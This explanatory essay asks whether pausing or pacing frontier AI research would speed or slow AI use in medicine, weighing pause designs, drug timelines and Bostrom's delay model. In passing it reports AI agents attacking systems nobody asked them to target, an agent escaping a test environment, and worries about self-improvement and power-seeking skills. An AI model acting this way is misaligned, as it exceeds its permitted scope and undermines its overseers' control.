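# Would a pause on frontier AI research speed or slow the use of AI in medicine and other sectors?

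## What a pause would stop, and how AI reaches patients

A pause on frontier AI research would be a binding halt, temporary or open-ended, to developing AI beyond a set limit. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which are trained for many tasks and include those behind chatbots, and the research meant to surpass them. Most advocates of a pause fear that developers will lose control of such systems, or that criminals and governments will misuse them. People disagree about whether a pause would speed or slow the use of AI in medicine. Some expect money, computing power and regulators' attention to move toward applying the AI that already exists. Others expect later cures, more cautious investors and weaker tools.

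The question became practical in 2026, when people who build frontier models began asking for ways to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask for a slowdown itself. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Several signatories also promised large benefits from AI. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, wrote of gains "from curing diseases to understanding the cosmos".

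In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow down while repeating his belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits that companies and democratic governments agree on together, and then coordination with authoritarian states. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, but objects that Amodei wants to help set the speed of a race that Anthropic is winning.

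Two further documents followed, and both are less strict than their titles suggest. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of these four measures limits how capable a model may become or how quickly. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not specify the first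 limit, an inspector or a penalty. In the proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they credit AI with helping to find treatments for diseases and call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

### Pause and pacing

These texts call for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier progress without pausing or stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks developers can build it safely. Supporters of a pause particularly reject the last claim. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower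 progress, so the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China.

The two are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Amodei would also let a government block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. A regulator that used this power often enough would produce something close to a pause. The effect on medicine would also depend on what the regulator blocked. Blocking training would leave hospitals with the models they have, while blocking a release would deny them a model that already exists.

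Individual companies have meanwhile taken short, voluntary steps to slow their own work. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it suspended both training and tests of its strongest models in September, after an agent got out of a test environment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. These steps offer little evidence about a binding halt across the industry, which no government has yet tried.

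### Five designs

How a pause would affect medicine depends largely on which computing it restricts. Training is the computing that makes a model, and inference is the computing that runs it for users. Applied AI, meaning AI built into a product or service for a particular use such as reading scans, needs inference every day but training only occasionally. That training is often for a specialised model, which covers a single domain, such as mammograms or protein structure, and usually takes far less computing power to train than a frontier model.

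The oldest of the five designs is a **cap on training computing power**. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asking for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. Later that year forecasters and safety advocates debated what a longer pause would involve. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, they broadly agreed that governments would ban models above a line, such as the training computing power of OpenAI's GPT-4, and enforce the ban by monitoring high-performance chips. Smaller models and new uses of existing ones would stay legal, perhaps under an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The cap would therefore stop the largest training runs but would not affect inference or most specialised models. A line drawn at GPT-4 would now fall below models in everyday use, so a legislature adopting it today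 would have to decide whether those models could stay in service.

A **ban limited to recursive self-improvement** is much narrower. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then does the same again. Amodei wants to prevent the full version, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He proposes a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. The waiting period itself would not keep the new model from customers, so a hospital or drug company could use it while Anthropic's own researchers could not yet use it to develop future models. Lifland estimates, with wide uncertainty, that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months.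 Banning this one practice would therefore slow the frontier as a whole, which makes it a form of pacing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that any enforced speed limit on AI progress would in effect ban the strongest form of self-improvement, since a company attempting it would break the limit.

Larsen and Dean (2026), also of the AI Futures Project, propose a third design in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a **shift of computing power away from capabilities research**. Companies would disclose how they use their chips, an independent auditor would check the disclosures, and a cap would limit the share used to make models more capable. The rest could serve customers or support safety research, and in the paper's illustration the customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. Of the five designs, this one comes closest to increasing applied AI by construction. Its effect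 would depend heavily on what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, put "narrow product development" outside the restricted category, which would presumably protect a tool for reading scans. But they would rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities work through, and they suggest dropping the exemption for products if it proves hard to judge. A frontier company training a large biology model could not be sure whether that work would be restricted.

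The fourth design, a **moratorium on new data centres**, draws its support from anger about electricity bills, water and jobs at least as much as from fear of advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a national moratorium, and New York has already passed its own, according to WNYC's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*. The idea has support in both parties. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes a similar call from Hawley, a Republican senator. A moratorium leaves existing data centres running and does not forbid any research. It is also the least precise way to pause frontier research, because a data centre can do training one month and inference the next. A company short of capacity could continue its research and ration its customers' access instead.

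The last option is an **international treaty halting advanced development**. Lifland names two candidates, the AI Futures Project's own Plan A and a stricter-sounding agreement, Plan S, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligent AI. Plan A would control the pace of frontier development as part of a wider package of policies, so not every treaty of this kind is a full pause. In Lifland's sequence, the United States pauses first, partly to show China that it is serious, and if talks fail it resumes development as slowly as it can without losing its lead. A treaty could leave today's medical products untouched when governments sign it. But *Pause For Thought* explains that as training methods become more efficient and chips improve, a dangerous model needs less hardware, so a lasting ban has to cover ever smaller computers. At some point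 it would cover the machines on which universities and medical companies train specialised models.

### From research to routine use

Deployment here means routine use in real settings, not a laboratory result, a pilot or a regulator's clearance. AI companies often use the word for the release of a model, which happens much earlier. Between release and routine use, a medical product has to go through research, clinical evidence, authorisation, a decision by insurers or health services to pay for it, purchase, and adoption by clinicians.

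LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, shows how long this can take for a diagnostic tool. It is a specialised model that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, a common cause of blindness, and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. The ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff founded the company behind it in 2010, after years of university research. The decisive trial, in 2017, tested it on 900 patients at ten American primary-care sites. It detected 87% of the people who had more than mild disease and cleared about 91% of those who did not. The FDA authorised it in April 2018, roughly three months after the company applied.

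Arranging payment took longer than the FDA's review. A dedicated billing code took effect only in January 2021, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, set a national price a year later. Each clinic still had to buy a camera, train staff, connect the results to its records and arrange appointments for patients who tested positive. Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues found about 15,000 claims under that code up to mid-2023 in a large database of American insurance claims. More than 35 million Americans have diabetes. Claims miss any use that nobody billed for, and this was the first product of its kind, so later tools may well have reached patients more easily. Even so, the product took about eight years to go from the company's founding to authorisation, and it was still rare five years later.

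AI-designed drugs are slowed at a different stage, testing in people. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the biological target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company went from choosing a target to naming a candidate drug in about 18 months, which commonly takes several years. Tests in people began around the start of 2022. In 2025 Zuojun Xu and colleagues published a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. That is encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial was mainly meant to test safety, so larger and longer trials were needed before any regulator could judge the drug.

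Typical figures give a sense of what remains after such a result. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, studied drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and found that the average approved drug took 10.5 years from its first human trial to approval:

| Stage | Average duration |
|---|---|
| Phase 1, mainly safety | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2, early signs of benefit | 3.6 years |
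| Phase 3, large confirming trials | 3.3 years |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years |

Only about 8% of the drugs that entered phase 1 won approval. At the average pace, a drug first tested in early 2022 would reach approval in 2032. Rentosertib was ahead of that schedule in 2025. After approval, insurers and health services have to agree on a price, and doctors have to learn which patients should get the drug.

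Neither product needed a frontier model, and several of the five designs would not have affected either one. But these products are not representative of all medical AI. A general-purpose chatbot can skip most of the stages, since a patient can ask it about a symptom on the day of its release. A hospital can also buy software for drafting letters or scheduling operations much as a bank or a warehouse would, without a clinical trial. Such tools follow the frontier more closely and are the norm in most other sectors.

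A pause speeds deployment if it leads to more use of AI than there would have been without it, and slows deployment if it leads to less. Growth in hospitals' use of AI after a pause would not show that the pause sped deployment, because use would probably have grown anyway. The answer can also change with the date. A pause could plausibly put more AI into clinics by the second year and still leave patients with fewer new drugs by the tenth. After about two years, most of any difference would come from products that regulators had already authorised, or that needed no authorisation, and from how quickly hospitals bought them. After five years, diagnostic tools now in trials would count as well. Drugs whose design began after the start of the pause would not have much effect until about the tenth year.

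## The case that a pause would speed deployment

The idea that society could halt frontier research and still have AI's benefits predates the debate about pacing. A few weeks after ChatGPT's release, Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, responded to people who feared that slower progress would deprive their generation of life-changing medicines. She thought that wider use of existing techniques, at their existing scale, could plausibly do a lot for longevity and other medicine. She wrote that if developers concentrated on narrow medical systems, it "doesn't sound crazy" to imagine more progress against ageing than otherwise. She noted that others disagreed.

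*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter, is the best-known call for a pause. It proposed a six-month pause on frontier systems, not "a pause on AI development in general", and asked developers to refocus on making existing systems more accurate, safe, transparent and robust. Its signatories looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society would reap the rewards and have time to adapt. Hospitals also want accurate and robust products, so this refocusing would plausibly have helped applied AI. But the signatories claimed only that people could enjoy AI's benefits during a pause in frontier development. The claim that a pause would bring those benefits sooner is stronger and needs a further argument.

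Nobody seems to have published that further argument whole. Its parts are scattered across several authors, some of whom oppose a pause, and they fit together roughly as follows:

1. Existing models can do more than people use them for.
2. A pause would free researchers, data work and computing power for fields such as biology.
3. Once tools stopped changing, hospitals could test and buy them more easily.
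4. Settled rules would draw in investors who now wait.

### Unused capability

A capability overhang is the gap between what existing models can do and what people use them for. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, describes it from the companies' side. Thompson, a technology business analyst, rejects the case for pacing because he doubts that anyone can foresee the dangers well enough and trusts people to work things out as they go. But he also thinks that models have improved so fast that the frontier companies have fallen behind their own products, and that slower improvement would let them catch up. He believes that the companies are sincerely concerned about safety and that pacing would also suit them commercially.

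One sign of an overhang is how much a model's usefulness depends on its harness, the software that gives it files, tools and instructions. Thompson attributes the appeal of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, more to changes in Anthropic's programming harness, Claude Code, than to the model itself. Developers could keep improving harnesses throughout a pause. *When will language models be good enough?* questions whether the latest improvements in models matter for most uses. It describes a programming task that a weaker model with suitable tools would probably have done better, and cites reports that small models far from the frontier already make useful coding agents.

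Most of this evidence comes from programming, where a user can run the code to see whether it works. A clinic may not learn for months whether advice was right, so the overhang in medicine could be much smaller, and only clinical trials can show how large it is.

A pause would speed adoption only if it removed something that now holds adoption back. With a large overhang, a pause would do little to slow adoption for some years, because hospitals would still have plenty of existing AI to adopt, but that would not make adoption faster. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that benefits arrive when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, but that is a reason to work on deployment with or without a pause.

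Some supporters of a slowdown argue that an economy needs five to ten years to absorb a major new technology, because workers have to retrain and contracts have to run out. On this view, a new model every few months adds disruption without benefit. In 2023 this reasoning led to a proposal to limit the growth of the largest training runs to 58% a year, which would have delayed OpenAI's release of GPT-4 from March 2023 to March 2029. Critics replied that organisations skip generations, since a company adopting language models today does not start with the oldest and work forward. Thompson's experience supports the critics. Within a few months of adopting AI coding tools, he had started several software projects and finished a few. Someone who needs nobody's approval can absorb a new model almost at once, so any limit on absorption probably varies a lot between sectors.

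Frontier research also leads to ordinary products. *Still So Early* gives the example of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model that roughly matched the company's Sonnet 4 at a third of the cost and twice the speed. Sonnet 4 had been among the best models available about five months earlier. Cheap models matter to a hospital that wants to run one on every patient record. A pause on frontier training would probably not stop developers from making smaller versions of existing models, but they would eventually run out of better ones to copy.

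### Freed researchers, data and chips

A pause could redirect resources, most clearly computing power, from research to deployment. In Larsen and Dean's illustration of their plan, the share of a company's computing power used for research to make models more capable falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the difference goes to serving customers. These figures are only examples, but they suggest how much computing power a pause could release. Customers would probably want it. Thompson argues that AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use so much computing power that the industry needs all the capacity it is building. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) makes a related argument about competition with China, that a country with more chips can run more AI workers across its economy.

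This argument depends on companies moving their chips and researchers to applied AI, when they could instead cut spending or let the researchers leave. It also depends on applied AI being short of chips and researchers. For LumineticsCore, the eye-screening product, payment and adoption were bigger obstacles. Cheaper inference would do more for a hospital that already pays by the page for a chatbot to draft letters.

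### A ban limited to self-improvement

The most detailed argument that a pause could speed up research itself comes from a supporter of a ban on recursive self-improvement alone. The supporter begins with a familiar case for racing ahead, that powerful AI would cure cancer and slow ageing, and accepts that a pause would delay such gains in the long run. But the supporter argues that a well-designed pause could bring them closer in the short run.

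The argument starts from the view that only a small part of AI is deeply dangerous, namely AI used for AI research, chip design and AI-related programming. The pause would ban efforts to make models more capable in general, research on the remaining obstacles to human-level AI, and training on long tasks that teach strategic skills a model could use to seize power. People could still use coding assistants to build ordinary apps, mathematicians could still use AI to prove theorems, and biologists could still develop successors to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

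The proponent expects a pause to free up resources because AI progress is uneven. A model becomes good at the things its developers train it on, and they have to pay for the data and scored practice tasks. A company that spends this money on automating AI research cannot also spend it on biology. The proponent also forecasts that, without a pause, companies racing to build self-improving AI would outbid everyone else for chips, leaving universities and drug companies with very little computing power even if the resulting AI proved safe. If that forecast is right, a pause could speed up medical research by leaving chips for others to rent, even if no researchers moved into biology.

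The proponent expects specialisation to bring further gains, even under a strict cap on the computing power used in training. The proponent guesses that a model trained only on biology, with the entire computing and data budget of a current frontier model, would be 10 to 100 times more capable in that field, on the grounds that training in one field does fairly little for performance in another. The proponent reports no experiment to support this guess and does not define the unit, so a tenfold gain could mean ten times as many promising molecules or the same molecules at a tenth of the cost. The guess also depends on there being enough good biological data for a training run of that size, although much of it has to come from slow laboratory work. If general training helps with biology more than the proponent thinks, for instance by teaching a model to read papers and write code, a pure biology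 model would lose some of that help.

A better biology model would also help most with drug design, which AI has already sped up, as with rentosertib. A specialised model would shorten the trials and review that follow only if it picked drugs that fail less often or helped companies run trials differently.

The proponent concedes that progress in other fields would slowly fall behind what unrestricted development would have achieved, because the general models would be weaker. The proponent gives no date for this but thinks it could take longer than most people expect. The argument is weaker for new drugs, because the loss from weaker general models might already be large by the time drugs designed early in a pause reached patients. It fits hospital software and scientific tools better, because people can use them within months.

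The proponent also concedes that such a narrow ban would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can police a limit on chips mostly by finding and counting hardware, but for this ban they would have to continuously monitor the data and practice tasks used in every large training run. A company could say that it was including machine-learning problems because they also make its biology model better, and end up with a model that can improve AI. Coding assistants raise the same difficulty, because a model that can write a hospital's booking system can probably also write code for training another model. The proponent answers that companies would have less reason to cheat than under a broader ban, since they could remain enormously rich by selling AI for everything else.

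Another risk to the plan, which the proponent treats more lightly, is that a powerful biology model could help someone design a dangerous virus. The proponent thinks existing laws and institutions can probably manage this, as they do with other technologies. A less confident regulator might restrict large biology models, which are supposed to produce the medical gains.

### Tools that hold still

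A third argument is that a slower frontier would increase adoption, because testers could finish their work and buyers would have less to gain by waiting. A hospital that wants good evidence about a tool needs a trial of a particular version. If the developer replaces that version before the results appear, the hospital has to decide whether they still apply. A manager who expects a better and cheaper model next spring also has good reason to delay buying one now. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, expresses the general intuition in the subtitle "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", which adapts a military saying about saving time by not rushing.

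Some large companies cope with constant change in another way. Microsoft had built a major product for businesses around Anthropic's Claude Cowork, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Thompson that the company now uses a harness that can switch between models from several developers. Customers then don't have to depend on any one of them. This is less useful to a hospital that has to show that its tool is safe, because it would have to show this again each time the model changed.

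A pause would speed deployment in this way only if it stopped tools from changing. A cap on the largest training runs would let developers keep revising smaller models, and the ban on self-improvement would be intended to make biology models change faster. A hospital can also get some of the same stability without a pause if its contract requires the supplier to keep one version available and unchanged. The length of the pause would matter too. Few trials could begin, enrol patients and report within the six months that the Future of Life Institute asked for, and buyers who knew when the pause would end might wait for the tools released afterwards.

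### Settled rules and waiting investors

The last part of the case, which has the fewest explicit defenders, is that a pause would give governments time to write rules, and that investors who now hold back would fund applied AI once they knew the rules. The signatories of the 2023 open letter called for regulation, including new regulatory authorities, a system of auditing and certification, and liability for harm caused by AI. Certification and liability matter to anyone who funds a medical product, but the letter presents them as ways to make AI safe and does not mention investment.

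The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) comes closest to claiming that a pause would speed deployment. The institute says that stepping back can build trust between scientists and society and "subsequently accelerate progress". Its example is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Biotechnology grew enormously afterwards, though one success cannot show how much the rules contributed. The institute also admits that its proposed reforms would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", which weakens its argument because the pause it asked for would have ended before the rules were ready.

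This part of the argument holds only if investors are waiting mainly because of the rules, and not because they doubt that insurers will pay or that clinics will buy. Governments would also have to use the time to settle the rules that matter to a medical company, which often come from the FDA and insurers rather than a new agency for frontier models. And the pause must not create more doubt than it removes. Investors would want to know when it would end, whether a government could extend it, and whether it might later cover their own product. Economists would have to estimate how much such doubts reduce investment.

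Recent market evidence is slight. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, when Amodei proposed his waiting period. Investors evidently did not panic at this mild limit. But this was one morning's trading in one company, after a fall the week before, and it is weak evidence of whether anyone would fund a new tool for reading scans.

Grace, who leans toward slowing AI down, gives a more general reason for caution. She argues that ignorant or badly aimed regulation usually slows many things near its target, which is good enough for someone who only wants to slow a broad area of activity. Speeding up one particular thing is "a very different story", she says, and may require the regulator to understand it. Leicht also warns that until pacing is defined, its supporters will claim benefits that would not materialise.

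The case is harder to make because its four parts do not all favour the same kind of pause. Investors and hospitals would gain most from a simple, lasting rule, such as a fixed cap on computing power, but that cap could eventually limit large biology models too. The narrow ban would restrict biology research least, but the tools would keep changing and companies would have to argue with inspectors about the purpose of each training run.

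## The case that a pause would slow deployment

Even the supporter of a ban limited to self-improvement concedes that weaker general-purpose models would eventually hold other fields back. Opponents of a pause think this would happen soon. They argue that medical AI gets much of its ability from general models. Drug companies use these models to read papers, write analysis code and plan experiments, and hospitals use them to summarise records. When the general model improves, each of these uses can improve without anyone building a new medical system. A better laboratory method found this year also makes next year's discoveries easier. A pause would delay the next model and everything researchers would have built on it, and patients who died in the meantime would never benefit.

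Amodei has made one of the best-known forecasts of how AI could improve medicine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate how much people alive today would lose from a delay.

### Amodei's forecast

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, predicts that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He defines powerful AI as roughly millions of copies of a system that is more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and can work alone for days and direct laboratory equipment or human researchers. The 5 to 10 years begin when such a system exists. Within that period, he thinks medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan. He calls these predictions guesses, but hopes they are "educated and useful" ones.

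Amodei expects AI to do the whole job of a biologist, including choosing experiments and inventing methods, rather than just speed up data analysis. He argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a few broad discoveries, perhaps one a year, such as cheap genome sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Many could have come earlier. Researchers had known since the 1980s of the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool. He thinks that with far more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.

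He accepts that cells, animals and patients take time to respond, so he forecasts a tenfold acceleration rather than a hundredfold one. He also argues that clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. There is a separate dispute over how much trials and hospitals would limit the gains.

On Amodei's figures, a pause just before powerful AI arrived would delay a lot of medical progress. If biology would have advanced at ten times its ordinary rate, and a pause postponed this by one year, then five years after the original start date medicine would have made 41 years' worth of ordinary progress instead of 50. It would reach the 50-year mark about eleven months late. These are two measures of the same loss, though opponents of a pause will naturally prefer to cite the nine-year shortfall and supporters the eleven-month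 delay.

One reply is that medicine could still advance very fast by past standards if frontier research slowed. If pacing halved the acceleration, medicine would make 50 years of progress in ten years instead of five, a rate no earlier generation has seen. This answers the fear of stagnation, but the delay would still harm people who died during the second five years. The reply also fits pacing better than a pause, because a pause would limit biologists to whatever acceleration existing models can provide. Amodei's support for pacing suggests he thinks some slowing is compatible with his hopes for medicine.

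### Bostrom's go-or-no-go calculation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to heart surgery that might kill a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, so people are not safe in a world that never builds superintelligence either. He counts only the interests of people alive now, not those of future generations, whose possible loss is a central reason many people fear human extinction.

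His simplest model offers a choice between launching at once and never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine reduces everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, and keeps it there. At that rate a person would live for another 1,400 years on average. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. If *x* is the probability of failure, a launch raises life expectancy when:

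(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The threshold is so high because a successful launch yields 35 times as many years of life as a failed one destroys. The threshold drops quickly if the gain is smaller. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33%.

Bostrom's calculation shows only when average life expectancy would rise, and he is not recommending a 97% risk. One critic pointed out that the risk can also stand for the share of people killed. The same calculation would then justify a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. The simple model leaves out fairness between people and whether a person's thousandth year is worth as much as their fortieth. Bostrom addresses both later in the paper.

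### How long to wait

A more realistic choice is when to launch. During a delay, safety researchers can reduce the risk of catastrophe, but people go on dying of other causes. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, *t*, in years is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is the best choice.

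Suppose the launch carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and safety work reduces that risk by a tenth each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. The annual death rate is 1/40 before launch and 1/1,400 afterwards. One year of safety work cuts the risk to 18%, so the chance of surviving the launch rises from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 1/40. But about 1/40 of people die during that year. The gain and the loss almost cancel, and the formula gives a delay of only eight months, after which the risk is still almost 19%.

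Bostrom's equations give very different delays when the assumptions change:

| Assumptions, starting from a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 8 months |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years |
| The same discount, and life after launch twice as good | None |
| The same again, with diminishing value of extra years | About 1 year |
| Basic case, but with the death rate before launch halved | 6.6 years |
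| Basic case, but superintelligence adds only 20 years of life | 10.8 years |

Discounting means giving less weight to benefits the further away they are. At 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as one today. Most of the 1,400 years then count for very little, while the danger of dying at launch counts almost in full, so waiting longer is better. If life after launch would also be much better, discounting instead favors launching sooner, because each year of delay postpones the better life.

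People are more cautious when each extra year of life is worth less to them than the one before. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics on which doubling the number of years raises their value by about two-thirds, and this lengthens the best delay in the example from zero to about a year.

Across his models, long delays make sense mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety work reduces it at a moderate pace. A short delay is enough if the work goes very fast, and there is little reason to wait if it achieves almost nothing. With an initial risk of 95%, the basic formula gives a best delay of about 15 years. Many disagreements about a pause are therefore about the size of the initial risk, which is an input to the model.

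### What the model assumes

Bostrom's model weighs delay against catastrophe but does not show that superintelligence would produce the medicine. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026), he stresses that the 1,400-year estimate is hypothetical, assumes that medicine can eliminate deaths from ageing, and has no clinical evidence behind it. The model's result depends heavily on that estimate. If superintelligence brought 20 extra years of life instead of more than a thousand, the best delay would be almost eleven years, as the last row of the table shows.

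The model also has death rates fall on the day of the launch. Elsewhere in the paper Bostrom doubts that AI just short of human level would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach people around the world. Treatments designed by a superintelligence would presumably face the same delays, at least for a while. But adding a ten-year lag between launch and better medicine only raises the best delay in the basic case from eight months to nine, because each year of waiting still postpones the treatments by a year.

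A less obvious assumption, that 2.5% of people die each year before launch, matters more. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. The model's rate is higher because Bostrom treats everyone as equally likely to die in any year, when in fact most deaths come in old age and relatively few of the people alive now will die in the next few years. With the actual death rate, the best delay in the basic case would be roughly a decade. With discounting and a doubled quality of life, it would be about two years instead of none. The model therefore overstates the harm from a short delay, although every year of delay would still mean more deaths.

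Critics also say that Bostrom neglects other routes to a longer life. He agrees that effective treatments for ageing, whether from specialised AI or ordinary research, could justify a much longer wait. He writes that if people became confident that such treatments would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most people alive today could still expect to see it. But he does not estimate how likely such treatments are, though he models safety progress in great detail. One critic complained that the main results therefore rest on the assumption that the chance is close to zero.

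If specialised biology models advanced faster during a pause, fewer people would die during it, and a longer pause would be easier to justify. But the improvement would have to be large. Halving the death rate in Bostrom's model means doubling average remaining life from 40 years to 80, and no existing treatment comes close to that. He also finds that with a 3% discount rate, even a collapse in the death rate lengthens the best pause only moderately.

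When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the model's numbers and said that other important factors would bear on the best date for superintelligence. A commenter there said the calculation had "close to zero relevance for policy" but expected people to use the paper as a general argument for acceleration. The reply in the paper's defence was that concern for existing people is only one part of a plausible ethical view, and is worth studying separately. The statistician Olle Haggstrom is more critical in *Full speed ahead*. He reads both this paper and a recent one by Amodei as arguments for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, so his objection does not depend on concern for unborn generations.

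### Who would bear the cost

Old and young people would prefer different launch times, which an average doesn't show. In the basic version of the example, someone with five years left to live would want a launch at any risk below about 65%, while someone with 60 years left would prefer to wait about four years. Bostrom argues that the sick and the poor also have less to lose and more to gain, so a government that gave extra weight to the worst off should accept shorter delays.

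He rejects the idea that life after about 70 adds little value, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who would lose most from a pause are therefore those who are old and ill now, and they would probably die before any faster progress after the pause could help them.

Some of Bostrom's defenders go further and say that a government that paused AI would be harming these patients. One compared a pause to holding a gun to a surgeon's head. An opponent replied that the disease kills the patient, and that nobody has a right to a discovery that scientists have not made. Their dispute is about who is to blame for the deaths and does not affect how many there would be.

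The number of deaths that a pause would cause by delaying new treatments is easy to exaggerate. Lifland estimated that Amodei's waiting period would mean a delay of about two months, and about ten million people die worldwide in that time. The delay would cause that many deaths only if it set medicine back by the full two months and the delayed treatments would have saved everyone who died. Accidents, wars and poverty would still cause some of those deaths, and many patients would not get a new treatment in its first months.

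### Early and late pauses

Bostrom is open to some pauses. In a later version of his model, he separates the years before developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) from any pause between that point and its wide use. Safety researchers have to guess what the dangerous system will look like until it exists, when they can test it directly and perhaps use it to help with their work. He therefore assumes that safety improves very quickly for the first weeks or months of the pause, fairly quickly for about another year and slowly after that. The best pause in this model is often between a few months and a few years. In many of his scenarios it is also worth reaching AGI sooner, so that this testing can begin earlier.

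Bostrom's advice conflicts with a cap on training today, which would impose the delay before AGI exists, when he thinks it would improve safety less than it would just afterwards. His advice fits better with a leading company pausing to test a finished system before releasing it. He finds that kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But his conclusion depends on his guess that safety research becomes much more productive once AGI exists, and on people being able to stop at that point. Supporters of an early pause especially doubt that people could stop then, since a company that has just built AGI would have strong reasons to use it.

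Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. Research could move to less cooperative countries or into military programmes, a recession could follow, and a temporary ban could become permanent. Most relevant to hospitals, badly designed rules could add paperwork and slow useful applications without reducing the serious risks. A maker of software for reading scans might then face new costs even if its product needed no frontier model. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and the effect on medical software would depend on how legislators wrote the rules. A law restricting only the largest training runs would give the company little extra paperwork, but one requiring a licence for every medical use of a general-purpose model could delay products that are ready now.

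## The case that a pause would change little

Some people think that if frontier models stopped improving, patients would hardly notice for several years, though supporters and opponents of a pause both tend to assume they would. In this view, the pace of medical AI depends on other things: insurers decide what to pay for, hospitals have to reorganise work and train staff, lawyers disagree about who is liable for a mistake, and clinical trials take years. People who hold this view expect a short pause to have little effect in either direction.

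### Invention, application and diffusion

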